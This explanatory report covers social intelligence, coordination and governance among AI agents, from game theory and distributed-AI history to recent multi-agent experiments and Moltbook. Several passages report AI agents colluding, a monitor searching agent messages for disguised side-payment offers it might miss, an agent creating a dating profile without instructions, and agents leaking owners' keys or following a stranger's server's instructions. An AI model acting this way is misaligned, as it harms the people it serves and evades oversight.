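# Social intelligence in AI, and why coordination and governance have become central topics

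## What social intelligence, coordination and governance mean

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), social intelligence is the ability of AI systems to deal well with people or other AI systems. The term covers two different things, the skill of one system and the performance of a whole group, and writers easily shift from one to the other. Coordination means fitting the actions of several parties together so that they do not clash or duplicate one another. Governance means making, monitoring and enforcing rules for a group. All three matter more once AI systems not only answer questions but also buy, sell and schedule for their owners, because they then start to interact with each other.

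### Agents and the people they act for

An agent is a system that perceives its surroundings and acts in them to reach goals. In *The next frontier is not artificial intelligence, it's artificial societies*, the computer scientist Nick Jennings has in mind tasks such as booking a journey or managing a household's finances. Today an agent is usually a large language model (a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to produce text) with access to software tools and some form of memory.

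Firms already use AI agents for purchasing. Walmart uses agents from a company called Pactum to negotiate its small contracts with thousands of suppliers, according to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). A smaller firm, such as a chain of shops, might use an agent to buy 500 boxes of printer paper. The agent asks for quotes, haggles over price and delivery, and places an order. The chain is the agent's principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. If the suppliers also have agents, each with its own principal, the result is a multi-agent system, in which several agents' actions affect one another in a shared environment. Such a system can arise without anyone planning it, as soon as one agent's offer changes what another agent does.

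The first of the chain's two problems is getting its own agent to act as it intends, which researchers call alignment. An agent can fail its principal here simply by being incompetent. In 9,840 negotiations between language-model agents, Liang and Xu found that the weakest class of models accepted contracts that lost money for one of the parties 19.2% of the time, compared with 0.0% for the strongest class.

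The other problem is conflict between the principals. The chain wants a low price and the supplier a high one, and they would still disagree if both agents obeyed perfectly. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, call the relation between a principal and its agent "vertical" and the relation among several principals "horizontal". *Project Deal* (2026) is a small example of the horizontal relation. For a week, agents for 69 employees of the AI company Anthropic traded the employees' belongings and struck 186 deals, and no human approved a deal before it closed. Anthropic also ran parallel copies of the market with different models. Both agents worked for their principals each time, but the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Anthropic's larger model did the selling and for $38 when its smallest model did.

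### Two meanings of social intelligence

Psychologists first treated social intelligence as an ability of the individual. In *Intelligence and Its Uses*, Thorndike (1920) defined it as the ability to understand and manage people and "to act wisely in human relations", and distinguished it from ability with things and ability with ideas and symbols. In Thorndike's example, the best mechanic in a factory may fail as a foreman. Thorndike also doubted that anyone could measure social intelligence on paper. A child might pick out the worried face in a set of photographs, but most of the skill shows only with real people who have time to respond. *Social Intelligence* (2019), a review of the century since then, reports that most research has continued to treat it as a personal ability, by analogy with IQ.

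AI research adopted this picture. *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and Morency, 2024) divides the ability into six competencies, which the purchasing agent can illustrate. It has to notice that a supplier is in a hurry (social perception), know that a first offer is rarely final (knowledge), recall last year's late delivery (memory) and work out what the hurry implies (reasoning). It should also be able to imagine how the supplier would answer a different offer (social creativity), and it has to keep up its side of the conversation (interaction). These abilities do not always go together. *PerSo* (2026), a test of language models in persuasion scenarios, compares a cognitive task with a behavioural one. Models that do well on one tend to do well on the other, but some variants of the same model rank in the opposite order on the two tasks.

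Dafoe and colleagues use the same words differently, to mean "the ability of groups to effectively cooperate to solve the problems they face". *Artificial Social Intelligence* (2026) is closer to this group sense, proposing a field that would study how artificial agents interact, coordinate and coexist. To avoid confusion, this report uses "social skill" for the ability of one agent and "collective intelligence" for that of a group. An ant colony has a good deal of collective intelligence, though each ant has very little social skill. For AI, the more worrying case is the reverse, where socially skilled agents form a group that cooperates poorly.

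### How capable members can make a poor group

The standard demonstration is the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up. A retailer buys from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor and the distributor from a factory. Each player decides once a week how much to order. Goods take about two weeks to arrive, the players cannot talk, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. All four share the aim of meeting demand at the lowest total cost for the chain.

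Suppose the retailer normally sells 12 cases a week and keeps three weeks' sales, or 36 cases, in stock or on order. One week it sells 15. If it treats 15 as the new normal, it wants 45 cases, has 21 left, and orders 24. The wholesaler follows the same rule. Its orders have just doubled from 12 to 24, so it wants 72 cases, has 12 left, and orders 60. The retailer sold three more cases than usual, and the wholesaler ordered 48 more than usual. The next week sales fall back to 12, the retailer orders 3, and the wholesaler orders nothing. Each player did something reasonable given what it could see. Supply-chain researchers call this growth in swings from one step of the chain to the next the bullwhip effect.

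Language-model agents produce this effect too. In *MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026), four agents each ran one company in such a chain, while customers bought about 12 units a period, give or take 3. Amar measured the ratio of the variance of each company's orders to the variance of customer demand, so a ratio of 1 means a company passes swings on at their original size. A trivial script that ordered whatever its customer had just ordered had a ratio of about 1 or a little less in normal conditions. The agents' ratios were between 7 and 25 at the retailer and between 13 and 179 at the far end of the chain. The agents tended to order nothing for a while and then a large batch, although the game gave them no cost saving for batching. In five of six comparisons, the chain as a whole also finished with a lower game score than under the scripts.

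This was a small pilot with three small models, and its results were noisy. When Amar replayed one game with the same customer demand and settings, one of the figures changed 17-fold. But the two models that Amar reran amplified demand more than the trivial script did at every stage in both runs. Individual ability still matters. Long and colleagues found that stronger models cut the chain's costs a great deal, though ordering could still differ wildly between runs.

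### Coordination and cooperation

In the Beer Game, nobody wants the supply chain to fail. Other groups fail because their members want different things, and this requires a different remedy. Two drivers, A and B, approaching each other on a narrow road can illustrate both cases in their simplest form. In each cell, the first number is what A gets and the second is what B gets.

| | B keeps left | B keeps right |
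|---|---|---|
| A keeps left | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A keeps right | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Left is as good as right, provided both players choose the same side. Game theorists call an outcome a Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by changing its own move alone, and this game has two of them, both left and both right. The only difficulty is picking one, and talking is enough to solve it. If A announces "left" and B believes it, B's best move is left, and A then does best by keeping to its announcement. Dafoe and colleagues call such a self-enforcing pattern a convention, and point out that drivers can settle on one long before any law records it.

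Now let the shop chain's agent and a supplier's agent trade once. The supplier can send good paper or poor paper. The buyer can pay in full or invent a complaint and hold back part of the money. Honest dealing counts as cooperating and cheating as defecting, and neither sees the other's move before making its own. With the payoffs that New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses, the table is this:

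| | Supplier cooperates | Supplier defects |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Buyer defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the supplier cooperates, the buyer gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If the supplier defects, the buyer gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. The buyer does better by defecting in both cases, so it does not need to guess what the supplier will do. The table is symmetrical, so the same reasoning applies to the supplier. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* tells the original story, in which two prisoners each do better by confessing but do worse if both confess than if both stay silent, and describes it as a conflict between individual and group rationality.

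Exchanging promises to cooperate does not solve the problem, because the promises don't change the payoffs. A buyer that trusts the supplier's promise still gets 5 by breaking its own, and a buyer that distrusts it still prefers 1 to 0. The promise also carries no information, because an agent that plans to cheat gains when the other side cooperates, and will therefore make the same promise as an honest agent. Greater social skill does not obviously help, since two agents that understand each other perfectly will each know that the other is about to defect.

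Changing the payoffs or tying one player's move to the other's does help. A contract with a fine of 3 for cheating cuts the cheat's payoff from 5 to 2 if the other side cooperates and from 1 to −2 if it cheats, so cooperating becomes the better move in both cases. Dafoe and colleagues discuss conditional commitment, in which the buyer credibly binds itself to cooperate if and only if the supplier does. The supplier then chooses between 3 for cooperating and 1 for cheating.

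Repeated trade can also keep agents honest. Suppose each agent cooperates until the other cheats, then never cooperates again. Cheating gains 2 points now (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). If the chance of a further round is always *p*, the expected number of later rounds is *p*/(1 − *p*), so cheating brings no net gain as long as *p* is at least one half. This fails if the agents know which round is last. Cheating is the better choice in that round, so the agents have no future cooperation to protect in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Amar told the agents only that their game would last "about 12 periods", to limit such effects.

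Coordination, in the narrow sense, needs a shared expectation. Cooperation means acting so that all parties gain even where each has some reason not to, and it often needs something that holds the parties to it. Most real dealings are mixed-motive situations, in which interests partly agree and partly conflict. In haggling, for example, both sides want a deal but disagree about the price. Liang and Xu's agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations, but took about three rounds, compared with a theoretical benchmark of 1.25. Under the study's assumptions about how waiting reduces a deal's value, the delay reduced the available value by 21 to 34%.

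Cooperation among some agents is called collusion when it harms others or defeats the purpose of the system. For example, two suppliers whose agents keep prices high together escape their own prisoner's dilemma at the buyer's expense. To guard against collusion, Amar's rules let agents share stock figures and forecasts but barred them from offering one another side payments.

### Governing companies and governing agents

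Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that governance is more than what governments do. A government can regulate the companies that build AI, for instance by requiring them to test a model before release. But agents' dealings with one another can also have rules, such as that no agent may order more than it can pay for, and these may be written into software that no legislature has examined. They also argue that protocols, the fixed procedures by which agents exchange messages and hand over tasks, may affect agents' behaviour as much as laws will.

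Such rules differ in how strictly they can be enforced. In Amar's game, software blocked any order above 60 units or beyond a company's cash, and it intervened only 9 times in 864 decisions. No program could enforce the ban on side deals mechanically, so Amar searched the agents' public messages for suspicious phrases and had a person read the matches. The search found no offers of money, but nobody knows how many cleverly worded offers it would have missed.

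An institution is a lasting set of roles and rules, such as a court or a market, that works no matter who fills the roles. Evans and colleagues propose digital equivalents for AI agents, modeled on the courtroom, where "judge" and "attorney" are positions with known duties.

Most questions about coordination concern these rules among agents. Laws aimed at companies and owners also matter when they determine whether an agent's deal binds its principal and who pays if the deal goes wrong. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf do not yet exist. Until they do, an agent's promise to deliver may be no more binding than the promises players make before a prisoner's dilemma.

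Researchers disagree about where good behaviour in groups of agents will come from. One view is that social skill will follow from better individual models. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and Precup, 2021) implies this with its hypothesis that all of an agent's abilities, including social intelligence, can come from the pursuit of reward. Evans and colleagues hold that intelligence is social by nature, so more powerful AI will come from richer societies of agents and people. Jennings (2026), in *The Age of AI Societies*, and Dafoe and colleagues, in their research programme, argue that somebody has to design cooperation among agents with different owners and aims, however clever each agent becomes.

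## How AI research moved between single agents and societies of agents, 1970s to 2022

People who argue that somebody has to design cooperation among AI agents often say that AI research began with the individual mind and has only lately turned to groups. Dafoe and five co-authors gave a prominent version of this history in *Nature* in 2021. In a passage reprinted in The Living Library's *Cooperative AI*, they write that the field has long been steeped in "a kind of methodological individualism". Philosophers of social science use that term for the rule that a group's actions should be explained by what its members do. Dafoe and his co-authors use it more loosely, to say that researchers treat one machine in a world without other minds as the standard problem and leave everything social for later.

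AI textbooks focused mostly on single machines, and that focus still shapes how people define the field's basic terms. But a smaller group of researchers began working on societies of machines in the 1970s, and some of them announced a turn toward social questions more than thirty years ago.

### Why the solitary machine came first

The *Nature* paper calls research on single agents a sensible starting point, because an AI agent, like an infant, has to learn how its surroundings work before it can do much in them. A robot that can't find its way around a room is of little use to a team. But the comparison with infants is weaker than it looks, because infants depend on other people from birth and learn much of what they know about the world through them.

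Single-agent problems were also easy to teach and to use in tests. The usual textbook definition of an agent does not mention other agents. A lecturer can ask students for the shortest route through a maze because the question has a right answer, and researchers can compare two route-finding programs in the same way. Once a second agent with its own aims enters the maze, the best route depends on what that agent does, which in turn depends on what it expects the first agent to do.

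Kirsh (1991), in *Foundations of artificial intelligence*, set out five assumptions that divided the main research programmes of the time, all of them about what happens inside one mind. They were that intelligence rests on explicit knowledge and reasoning, that thought can be studied apart from perception and movement, that thought can be described in something like language, that learning can be studied later, and that a single architecture underlies nearly all thinking. Researchers disputed every assumption, and the robot builder Rodney Brooks and others of the same school rejected all five. But a researcher could accept or reject the whole list without taking any position on other minds. Kirsh mentioned research on groups of machines as one programme among several, and suggested describing it by its answers to the same five questions.

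### Distributed AI and the Contract Net

That research was called distributed AI. One of its forerunners was Hearsay-II, a program for understanding speech that a team at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1970s. Hearsay-II had separate modules that each handled one kind of knowledge, such as syllables, words or grammar. The modules read and wrote guesses on a shared data structure called a blackboard, rather than sending each other messages. For example, one module might post "two" and "too" as candidates for the same stretch of sound, and another might then raise the rating of "two" because it fitted the words on either side. Hearsay-II could be described as a small society or as a single well-organised agent, since all its modules belonged to one program and worked on one sentence.

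In June 1980, 22 people met for the first workshop on distributed AI. *Report on the Workshop on Distributed AI* (Davis, 1980) collects their contributions, starting with one by the computer scientist Nils Nilsson. Colleagues often asked Nilsson why anyone would try to build several cooperating intelligences before building one. He replied that an intelligent system might need so much knowledge that it could only work as many loosely connected parts, in which case distributed AI would have to come before ordinary AI.

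Nilsson also expected single machines to benefit. A program that can plan to ask another system for information can use similar methods to plan when to consult its own sensors, and a program that can reason about other AI systems can also reason about its human user. One risk was that a machine that routinely looks for other agents' plans might attribute purpose to processes that have none, and so develop "animistic theories" about its environment.

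Davis added an engineering argument that coordinating twenty medium-sized machines might be much easier than building one machine twenty times as large. This has not held up as a general rule, because the large language models of the 2020s came mostly from making single models bigger. It made more sense in 1980, because computing was much cheaper than communicating and some tasks were naturally spread out. Nilsson (1981), in *Distributed Artificial Intelligence*, considered military problems of this kind, where limits on communication favoured a network of loosely connected systems. A Carnegie Mellon group at the workshop was designing a network of microphones to track a remote-controlled model vehicle.

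The best-known product of this period is the Contract Net, a protocol that Reid Smith and Randall Davis developed for dividing work among computers. For example, a computer that can't track vehicles over a large area alone splits the area into districts, keeps one, and broadcasts an announcement for each of the others. Idle computers compare the announcements they receive and bid on the task that suits them best, giving details such as where their sensors are. The first computer, now the task's "manager", picks a bid and notifies the winner, the "contractor". The contractor may split its district again and become a manager itself. When it has finished, it reports its result to the computer that hired it.

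In this arrangement, the contractor picks among tasks and the manager picks among bids, and no central scheduler has to track what every machine is doing. The drawback is that a series of sensible local choices can add up to a poor overall plan. Suppose computer A needs 2 minutes for job 1 and 3 minutes for job 2, while B needs 3 minutes for job 1 and 10 for job 2. If job 1 comes up first, A wins it with the better bid and job 2 goes to B. The two jobs then take 12 minutes of computing in total, compared with 6 for the opposite assignment.

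The shop chain's purchasing agent does something very similar when it asks suppliers for quotes, but suppliers, unlike the machines in the Contract Net, have a reason to distort their answers. Davis wrote that distributed AI was to study "systems that are perfectly willing to accommodate one another". He left conflicting wishes to a neighbouring field, distributed processing, where people with unrelated tasks shared a network and had to worry about who could access what. Research on societies of AI systems therefore began by setting aside conflicting wishes, which are a large part of what makes human societies difficult.

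### Selfish agents and social knowledge

Durfee (1992), in *What Your Computer Really Needs to Know, You Learned in Kindergarten*, surveyed distributed AI after a dozen years and found researchers divided over the "benevolence assumption" that all agents share the same goal. Critics thought this assumption was contrived and held that independent agents would have to arrive at cooperation through self-interest. Defenders replied that engineers build the agents and can give them any goals they like. The two sides had different kinds of system in mind. A firm can give one goal to all the agents it owns, but a shop chain cannot choose the goals of its supplier's agent.

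Agents that share a goal still have to work out how to achieve it. Durfee gives the example of a car company where specialists in marketing, design and manufacturing all want a good, profitable car but disagree about how to make one, because each has different knowledge and interprets the goal based on it.

Researchers who assumed selfish agents turned immediately to the prisoner's dilemma. In 1986, Rosenschein and colleagues had proposed a way for such agents to cooperate. If each agent knows that the other reasons exactly as it does, both will make the same move. With the payoffs of the paper-buying example, the only possible results are then 3 each for cooperating and 1 each for defecting, so both cooperate without communicating. The argument works only if the agents are close copies of each other and know it. This is a strange assumption for agents from competing firms, although two agents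 that run on the same language model come closer to meeting it than any agents Rosenschein and colleagues could have had in the laboratory.

Other researchers relied on repeated encounters to keep agents honest. Work by 1992 also covered agents that make deals with adversaries, agents that lie when it benefits them, and "social laws" that every agent in a system must obey. Researchers still didn't know how honesty might develop among selfish agents that talk to each other repeatedly. Distributed AI already included most of the topics that people now associate with cooperation among AI agents, though only in very small worlds.

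Durfee organised the survey around a popular book's list of sixteen things people learn in kindergarten, ten of which concern dealing with others. He uses "flush" to discuss conventions about shared facilities and "share everything" to introduce the Contract Net. The survey opens with the statement that intelligence, "whatever it is, has a strong social component". Durfee supports this by arguing that tests of intelligence such as the Turing test, in which a person judges a machine by conversing with it, require the machine to take part in a society. The argument is weaker than it seems, because conversation can also be used to examine things that aren't social, as when a doctor asks a patient about a broken leg.

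Carl Hewitt and Les Gasser had a better argument. In *Organizational Semantics*, Hewitt (1987) proposed running large computer systems with mechanisms like those of large human organisations, because both have to act on inconsistent beliefs and conflicting proposals. If a firm's sales database lists an order as shipping on Friday and its warehouse database lists it as shipping on Monday, a program that pools the two could derive any conclusion, since in standard logic anything follows from a contradiction. In a firm, somebody rings the warehouse or a manager with the authority to settle the matter does so, and Hewitt wanted computer systems to have some equivalent. Gasser went further and made the group the starting point of the theory, so that what counts as knowledge depends on what several participants continue to treat as settled. Evans and colleagues' view that intelligence is social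 by nature is therefore at least 35 years old within AI.

These researchers were visible in the wider field. Hewitt's and Gasser's 1991 papers appeared in the same volume of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* as Kirsh's essay. dblp's table of contents for *Artificial Intelligence, Volume 47* (1991) lists them between Nilsson and Brooks, two of the most prominent people in AI. Nilsson, who had argued in 1980 that distributed AI might have to come first, contributed a paper about logic.

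Sociologists also took an interest in AI, but as a source of tools for their own work. Seven of them met at the University of Illinois in 1993, and William Sims Bainbridge and the others published the results the next year as *Artificial Social Intelligence*. They wanted to use techniques such as neural networks and expert systems to make theories more rigorous and to analyse texts, and they even hoped that this might rescue sociology from stagnation. The report has little in common with the 2026 proposal of the same title, which is for a science of interacting artificial agents, and it is little evidence that AI research was becoming more social.

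### Why this work stayed at the side

In *A DAI Perspective on Cooperating Knowledge-Based Systems*, written around 1994, Huhns reports that distributed AI (DAI) was growing while AI as a whole was not. Huhns expected processors to end up in everything. For example, if a toaster that detects when the toast is done is connected to a coffee pot that detects when the coffee is ready, they form a multi-agent system and should have both ready at about the same time.

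The next few years seemed to confirm this optimism. In a 1995 paper that became a standard reference, Michael Wooldridge and Nick Jennings defined an intelligent agent as one that has autonomy, reacts to events, takes the initiative and has "social ability", meaning that it interacts with other agents, and perhaps with people, through some shared language. This departed from the textbook definition, because an agent that never interacted with another would no longer fully qualify.

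Research on rules for agents came next, especially after 2000. A group near Barcelona developed what it called electronic institutions, modeled on a local fish auction. Software agents took roles such as buyer or auctioneer. An agent could speak only through a program called a governor, which blocked any message the rules didn't allow at that stage of the auction. Evans and colleagues' digital courtroom has the same basic design.

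The social tradition had theories, protocols and a standard definition, but it did not become the main line of AI. One reason is that engineers had to prepare everything by hand. Durfee notes that most of the research gave agents "explicit, predesigned, unambiguous communication protocols". A computer that joins a Contract Net, for example, has to be programmed in advance to recognize an announcement, phrase a bid and interpret the words in it. This works when one team builds all the machines, but much less well in the open systems that Hewitt, Gasser and Huhns cared about, where strangers' programs can join.

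Dafoe and colleagues similarly attribute slow progress in some areas to the complexity of the problems. Researchers had long recognised that open systems with many kinds of agents need agents that can learn to adapt to one another, but the learning methods of the 1990s were not good enough for this. Much better methods came in the 2010s from people who worked on images, speech and games, few of whom had learned about the Contract Net in their training. This is one reason for the complaint that current work repeats old results.

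The two communities also drew on different fields. Huhns writes that mainstream AI looked to psychology for its ideas, while distributed AI looked to sociology, economics and management science. There was little practical pressure to unite the communities, because few autonomous programs with different owners needed to work together, and appliances like Huhns's toaster mostly stayed unconnected.

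### How learning systems returned to groups through games

The learning systems of the 2010s did interact with other agents, but most of the famous results came from two-player zero-sum games, a narrow setting in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Backgammon and chess programs had produced similar results in the 1990s. Programs for Go, two-player poker and the video game StarCraft II followed between 2016 and 2019.

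The *Nature* commentary lists several good reasons why such games are attractive. People cherish them, and researchers can measure progress by whether the program beats its opponent. A program can also train against copies of itself, so it always has an opponent of its own standard. Finally, zero-sum games have simpler solutions than games in which the players could gain by cooperating.

Two-player zero-sum games are simpler because every finite one has a safe strategy, which guarantees the best result a player can secure whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, the safe strategy is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. A player who does this will break even on average against any opponent, including one who knows the plan. If the table of payoffs is small enough to write out, linear programming can find the safe strategy efficiently. Go and chess are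 far too large for that, but programs that train by self-play still have a well-defined target to approach.

Two-player zero-sum games are also convenient because their solutions are interchangeable, a point Dafoe and colleagues mention only in passing. If there are several equilibria, each player can pick a different one and play its own half, and the result is still an equilibrium with the same score. This is not true for the two drivers on the narrow road, who crash if A follows one equilibrium and B follows the other.

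This matters a great deal for self-play. A zero-sum player that has come close to the safe strategy by practising against itself should hold up fairly well against unfamiliar opponents. But a driving program that practised only with its own copies might settle on driving on the left, score perfectly, and then collide with drivers who keep right. Dafoe and colleagues report a somewhat similar problem on real roads, where self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles struggled with assertive human drivers who, for example, inch forward at junctions.

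Researchers thus returned to groups through games of pure conflict, the only kind in which players have nothing to gain by cooperating. Such games are unusual. Dafoe and colleagues cite a classification of two-player games in which each player has two moves. It distinguishes 144 games by how the players rank the four outcomes, and in the overwhelming majority the players share some interest. Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, since any two can usually gain by teaming up against the third.

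To find out how far this had skewed research, Dafoe and colleagues used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort papers about several agents into common interest, mixed motives and pure conflict. They then counted citations to see which of these papers different fields cited.

| Field of the citing papers | Share of multi-agent citations that went to pure-conflict work |
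|---|---|
| Machine learning and reinforcement learning | about 10–15% |
| Other multi-agent research | 4% |
| Economics | 2% |

Reinforcement learning, the method behind most of the game-playing programs, is learning by trial and error from rewards. Papers in machine learning and reinforcement learning cited pure-conflict work at least five times as often as economics papers did, and at least two and a half times as often as other multi-agent papers did. That supports the charge of bias, but it doesn't show that machine learning researchers ignored everything else, since 85 to 90% of the field's multi-agent citations went to other work. Dafoe and colleagues also acknowledge that the keywords are a rough proxy. A paper may cite a famous Go program for its neural network, for example, and not because Go has two players.

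Research on poker, a game of pure conflict, produced a method that other researchers later used to improve play in mixed-motive games. In this method, called counterfactual regret minimisation, a program repeatedly calculates how much better it would have done with a different move and shifts towards the moves that would have improved its result.

### The first mixed-motive results

By the end of the 2010s, the field was moving away from games of pure conflict. Some researchers chose games of common interest, such as the card game Hanabi, in which all players share one score, and Overcooked, in which they run a kitchen together. Others built team games, in which players cooperate with their teammates and compete against other teams.

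In 2017, Joel Leibo and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind took an influential step towards studying mixed motives by introducing sequential social dilemmas. In the textbook prisoner's dilemma, a player just picks "cooperate" or "defect". In a sequential social dilemma, an agent moves around a small world for many steps, and whether it is cooperating depends on its whole pattern of actions.

In one of these worlds, two agents collected apples and could fire a beam that removed the other from play for a while. Firing earned no reward in itself. The learning agents mostly coexisted while apples were plentiful and fired more when apples were scarce. In another world, two wolves received a larger reward if both were nearby when one caught the prey. Agents with larger neural networks fired more in the apple game and hunted together more in the wolf game. The extra capacity seems to have helped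 agents learn harder strategies that increased their reward, whether or not those strategies were cooperative.

Dafoe and colleagues prepared their research programme for a workshop on cooperative AI at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2020. They asked AI researchers to move from zero-sum games towards social dilemmas and to connect their work with the social sciences. They considered this urgent because cooperation depends heavily on established conventions and protocols, and poor ones may be hard to change once AI systems that follow them are widespread in society.

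Little of this would have surprised researchers who had long worked in distributed AI. Dafoe and colleagues credit Sarit Kraus with arguing in 1997 that researchers should study mixed motives as well as common interest. Their own call was new because it came from within the dominant tradition, as they describe themselves as immersed in deep learning and reinforcement learning. According to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), the group also thought cooperative intelligence was unlikely to emerge as a by-product of research on other kinds of AI.

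Two years after the workshop, Meta presented Cicero, a program that plays Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private before each turn and then all move at once, and no promise is binding. One part of Cicero predicted what the other players would do and chose its moves. A language model then wrote messages to match the plan. Over 40 online games against people, Cicero scored 25.8% on average, about twice the human average of 12.4%, and ranked in the top tenth of those who played more than one game.

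Cicero was a large advance in social skill because it had to win people's trust in ordinary language. It is less encouraging as a model of cooperation, because two allies in Diplomacy can both gain only at other players' expense. The seven scores in each game add up to 100%, so Cicero's average score of 25.8% left the other six players with an average of 12.4%.

Daniel Bobrow was calling for a shift toward interaction in AI by 1990, so the field can hardly have discovered the idea in 2020. As president of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, he told its members that year that interaction was the challenge for the decade. *Dimensions of interaction* (Bobrow, 1991), the printed address, called for systems that coordinate through mutual commitments and share resources fairly without central planning. Durfee's bibliography lists it with the subtitle "A shift of perspective in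 artificial intelligence".

The word "shift" does fit the narrower community that built the learning systems, whose members moved within about five years from games of pure conflict to games with some room for cooperation. AI research as a whole is better described as two traditions that began to merge. Researchers in one had raised most of the questions, while researchers in the other had built agents that could learn. By the end of 2022, combining the two had produced results in a handful of games. Outside finance and online advertising, hardly anyone yet used an autonomous program that routinely dealt with other people's programs.

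## Why coordination and governance have drawn attention since 2023

The most likely reason for the recent interest is that language models became agents, and agents with different owners began to interact. In the same few years, companies started to give single tasks to large teams of agents, newspapers reported failures, and funders put money into the subject. Some researchers also suspect that much of the growth is old work under a new label. Each explanation has some merit, but the quality of the evidence varies widely.

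### Agents that can deal with strangers

Programmers have wanted agents to do business with each other across the internet since the 1990s. Petrova, Puzikov and colleagues (2025), in *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI*, explain the long delay by how designers tried to make messages understandable. In the 1990s, every agent on a platform had to use the same formal message language. In the 2000s, supporters of the "Semantic Web" asked website owners to label their content so that programs could read it. Language models can mostly work out the meaning without a shared formal language or labels. For example, the shop chain's agent could use a language model to read a supplier's price list as it is. Under the earlier approaches, both firms would have needed the same messaging standard, or the supplier would have had to tag every price.

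This removes much of the obstacle that Durfee described in 1992, when agents could communicate only through protocols that engineers had designed in advance. Petrova and colleagues conclude that the agents had been the bottleneck, rather than the network between them. Nobody had a reason to adopt complicated standards for agents that could do little of value.

Companies then built ways for the models to act. OpenAI's function calling (June 2023) let a model use other software. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (November 2024) gave agents a common way to reach tools and data, and Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (April 2025) gave them a way to find and message each other. Visa, Mastercard and Stripe added protocols for payments. This work is good evidence that large companies expect agents with different owners to interact, since protocols between such agents would otherwise be pointless,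 but it is weaker evidence of how often they interact now. The agent standards of the 1990s also had serious backers but never spread across the open web.

### OpenClaw and Moltbook

The most famous case of agents meeting in large numbers began with OpenClaw, a free agent program that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first released, under another name, in November 2025. It runs continuously on its owner's computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) reports that it keeps some memory by reading the log of that day and the day before at the start of each session. A scheduler wakes it every 30 minutes to work through a checklist, so it can act without being asked. In February 2026, a student's agent created a profile on an experimental dating site and began screening matches, without explicit instructions to do either.

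Moltbook, a discussion site where only AI agents are supposed to post, opened on 28 January 2026 and claimed 1.5 million registered agents within 72 hours. The security company Wiz soon found that anyone could read and edit the site's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million agents belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 agents per person. The site did not limit how many agents one person could register and could not check whether an "agent" was an AI. *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) adds that one researcher showed a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts.

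The number of registered agents is therefore a poor measure of how many took part. On 3 March the site's own counter showed 2,852,409 agents and 1,772,183 posts. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts up to 9 March for *Form Without Function* and found that 120,811 accounts had written them, about 4% of those registered. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the collection missed at least a quarter of the posts.

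The agents that did post rarely had back-and-forth exchanges. Half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds, but 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads, and in 85.6% of conversations no reply received a reply. Only 3.3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22 to 60% on human social networks.

Zerhoudi and colleagues trace this behaviour to the way agents join. The owner installs a file that tells the agent to add Moltbook to its recurring checklist. Every half hour, the agent then downloads a second file from Moltbook's server and follows its steps, which are to check the feed and perhaps comment or post. Agents ignored general advice such as "upvote good posts" until the site's operators made it an explicit step. When the operators redesigned the file at the start of March, daily posts fell by half.

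Moltbook is poor evidence that agents form societies on their own. It supports the deployment explanation better, because within days thousands of people let their agents take instructions from a stranger's server and read text written by strangers' agents. Some agents shared access keys to their owners' other services in private messages, which the open database then exposed. Even if the agents' conversations have little substance, somebody has to decide who may change those instructions and who is liable for such a leak. Meta bought Moltbook that March, so it evidently saw some value in the site.

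### Teams of thousands

Agents also interact because one owner runs many of them. In a typical programming team, one agent plans, another writes the code and a third reviews it. Much larger teams now exist. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026.

Coordination gets harder quickly as a team grows. A group of *n* agents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten agents form 45 pairs and 10,000 agents form nearly 50 million. Agents in a group that large can't all keep each other informed, and somebody has to decide who reports to whom and who may delegate work to whom. The Contract Net addressed the same problem for far fewer machines.

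But a large team differs from a society. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) propose that a society of agents needs four properties: objectives that belong to each agent or its user, shared rules, autonomy, and enough scale and lasting interaction to produce patterns that nobody can predict from the individual agents. The programming team lacks the first, since its members exist only to serve one project. A simulation of 10,000 agents that the paper discusses produced political polarisation, but its designers had given the agents cooperative goals and fixed all the rules. Lee and colleagues think no existing system has all four.

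Scale therefore explains much of the interest in coordination but less of the interest in governance. A company that owns all 10,000 agents can quickly rewrite their instructions if they interfere with each other, whereas firms with separate agents need rules they all accept.

### Failures, real and imagined

Reported failures explain the timing less well. In February 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warned of miscoordination (agents fail to cooperate despite sharing a goal), conflict (they fail to cooperate because their goals differ) and collusion. The foundation also wrote that most of the dynamics it described had not yet emerged. Researchers were worried before many failures had been reported, as Dafoe and colleagues had been in 2020.

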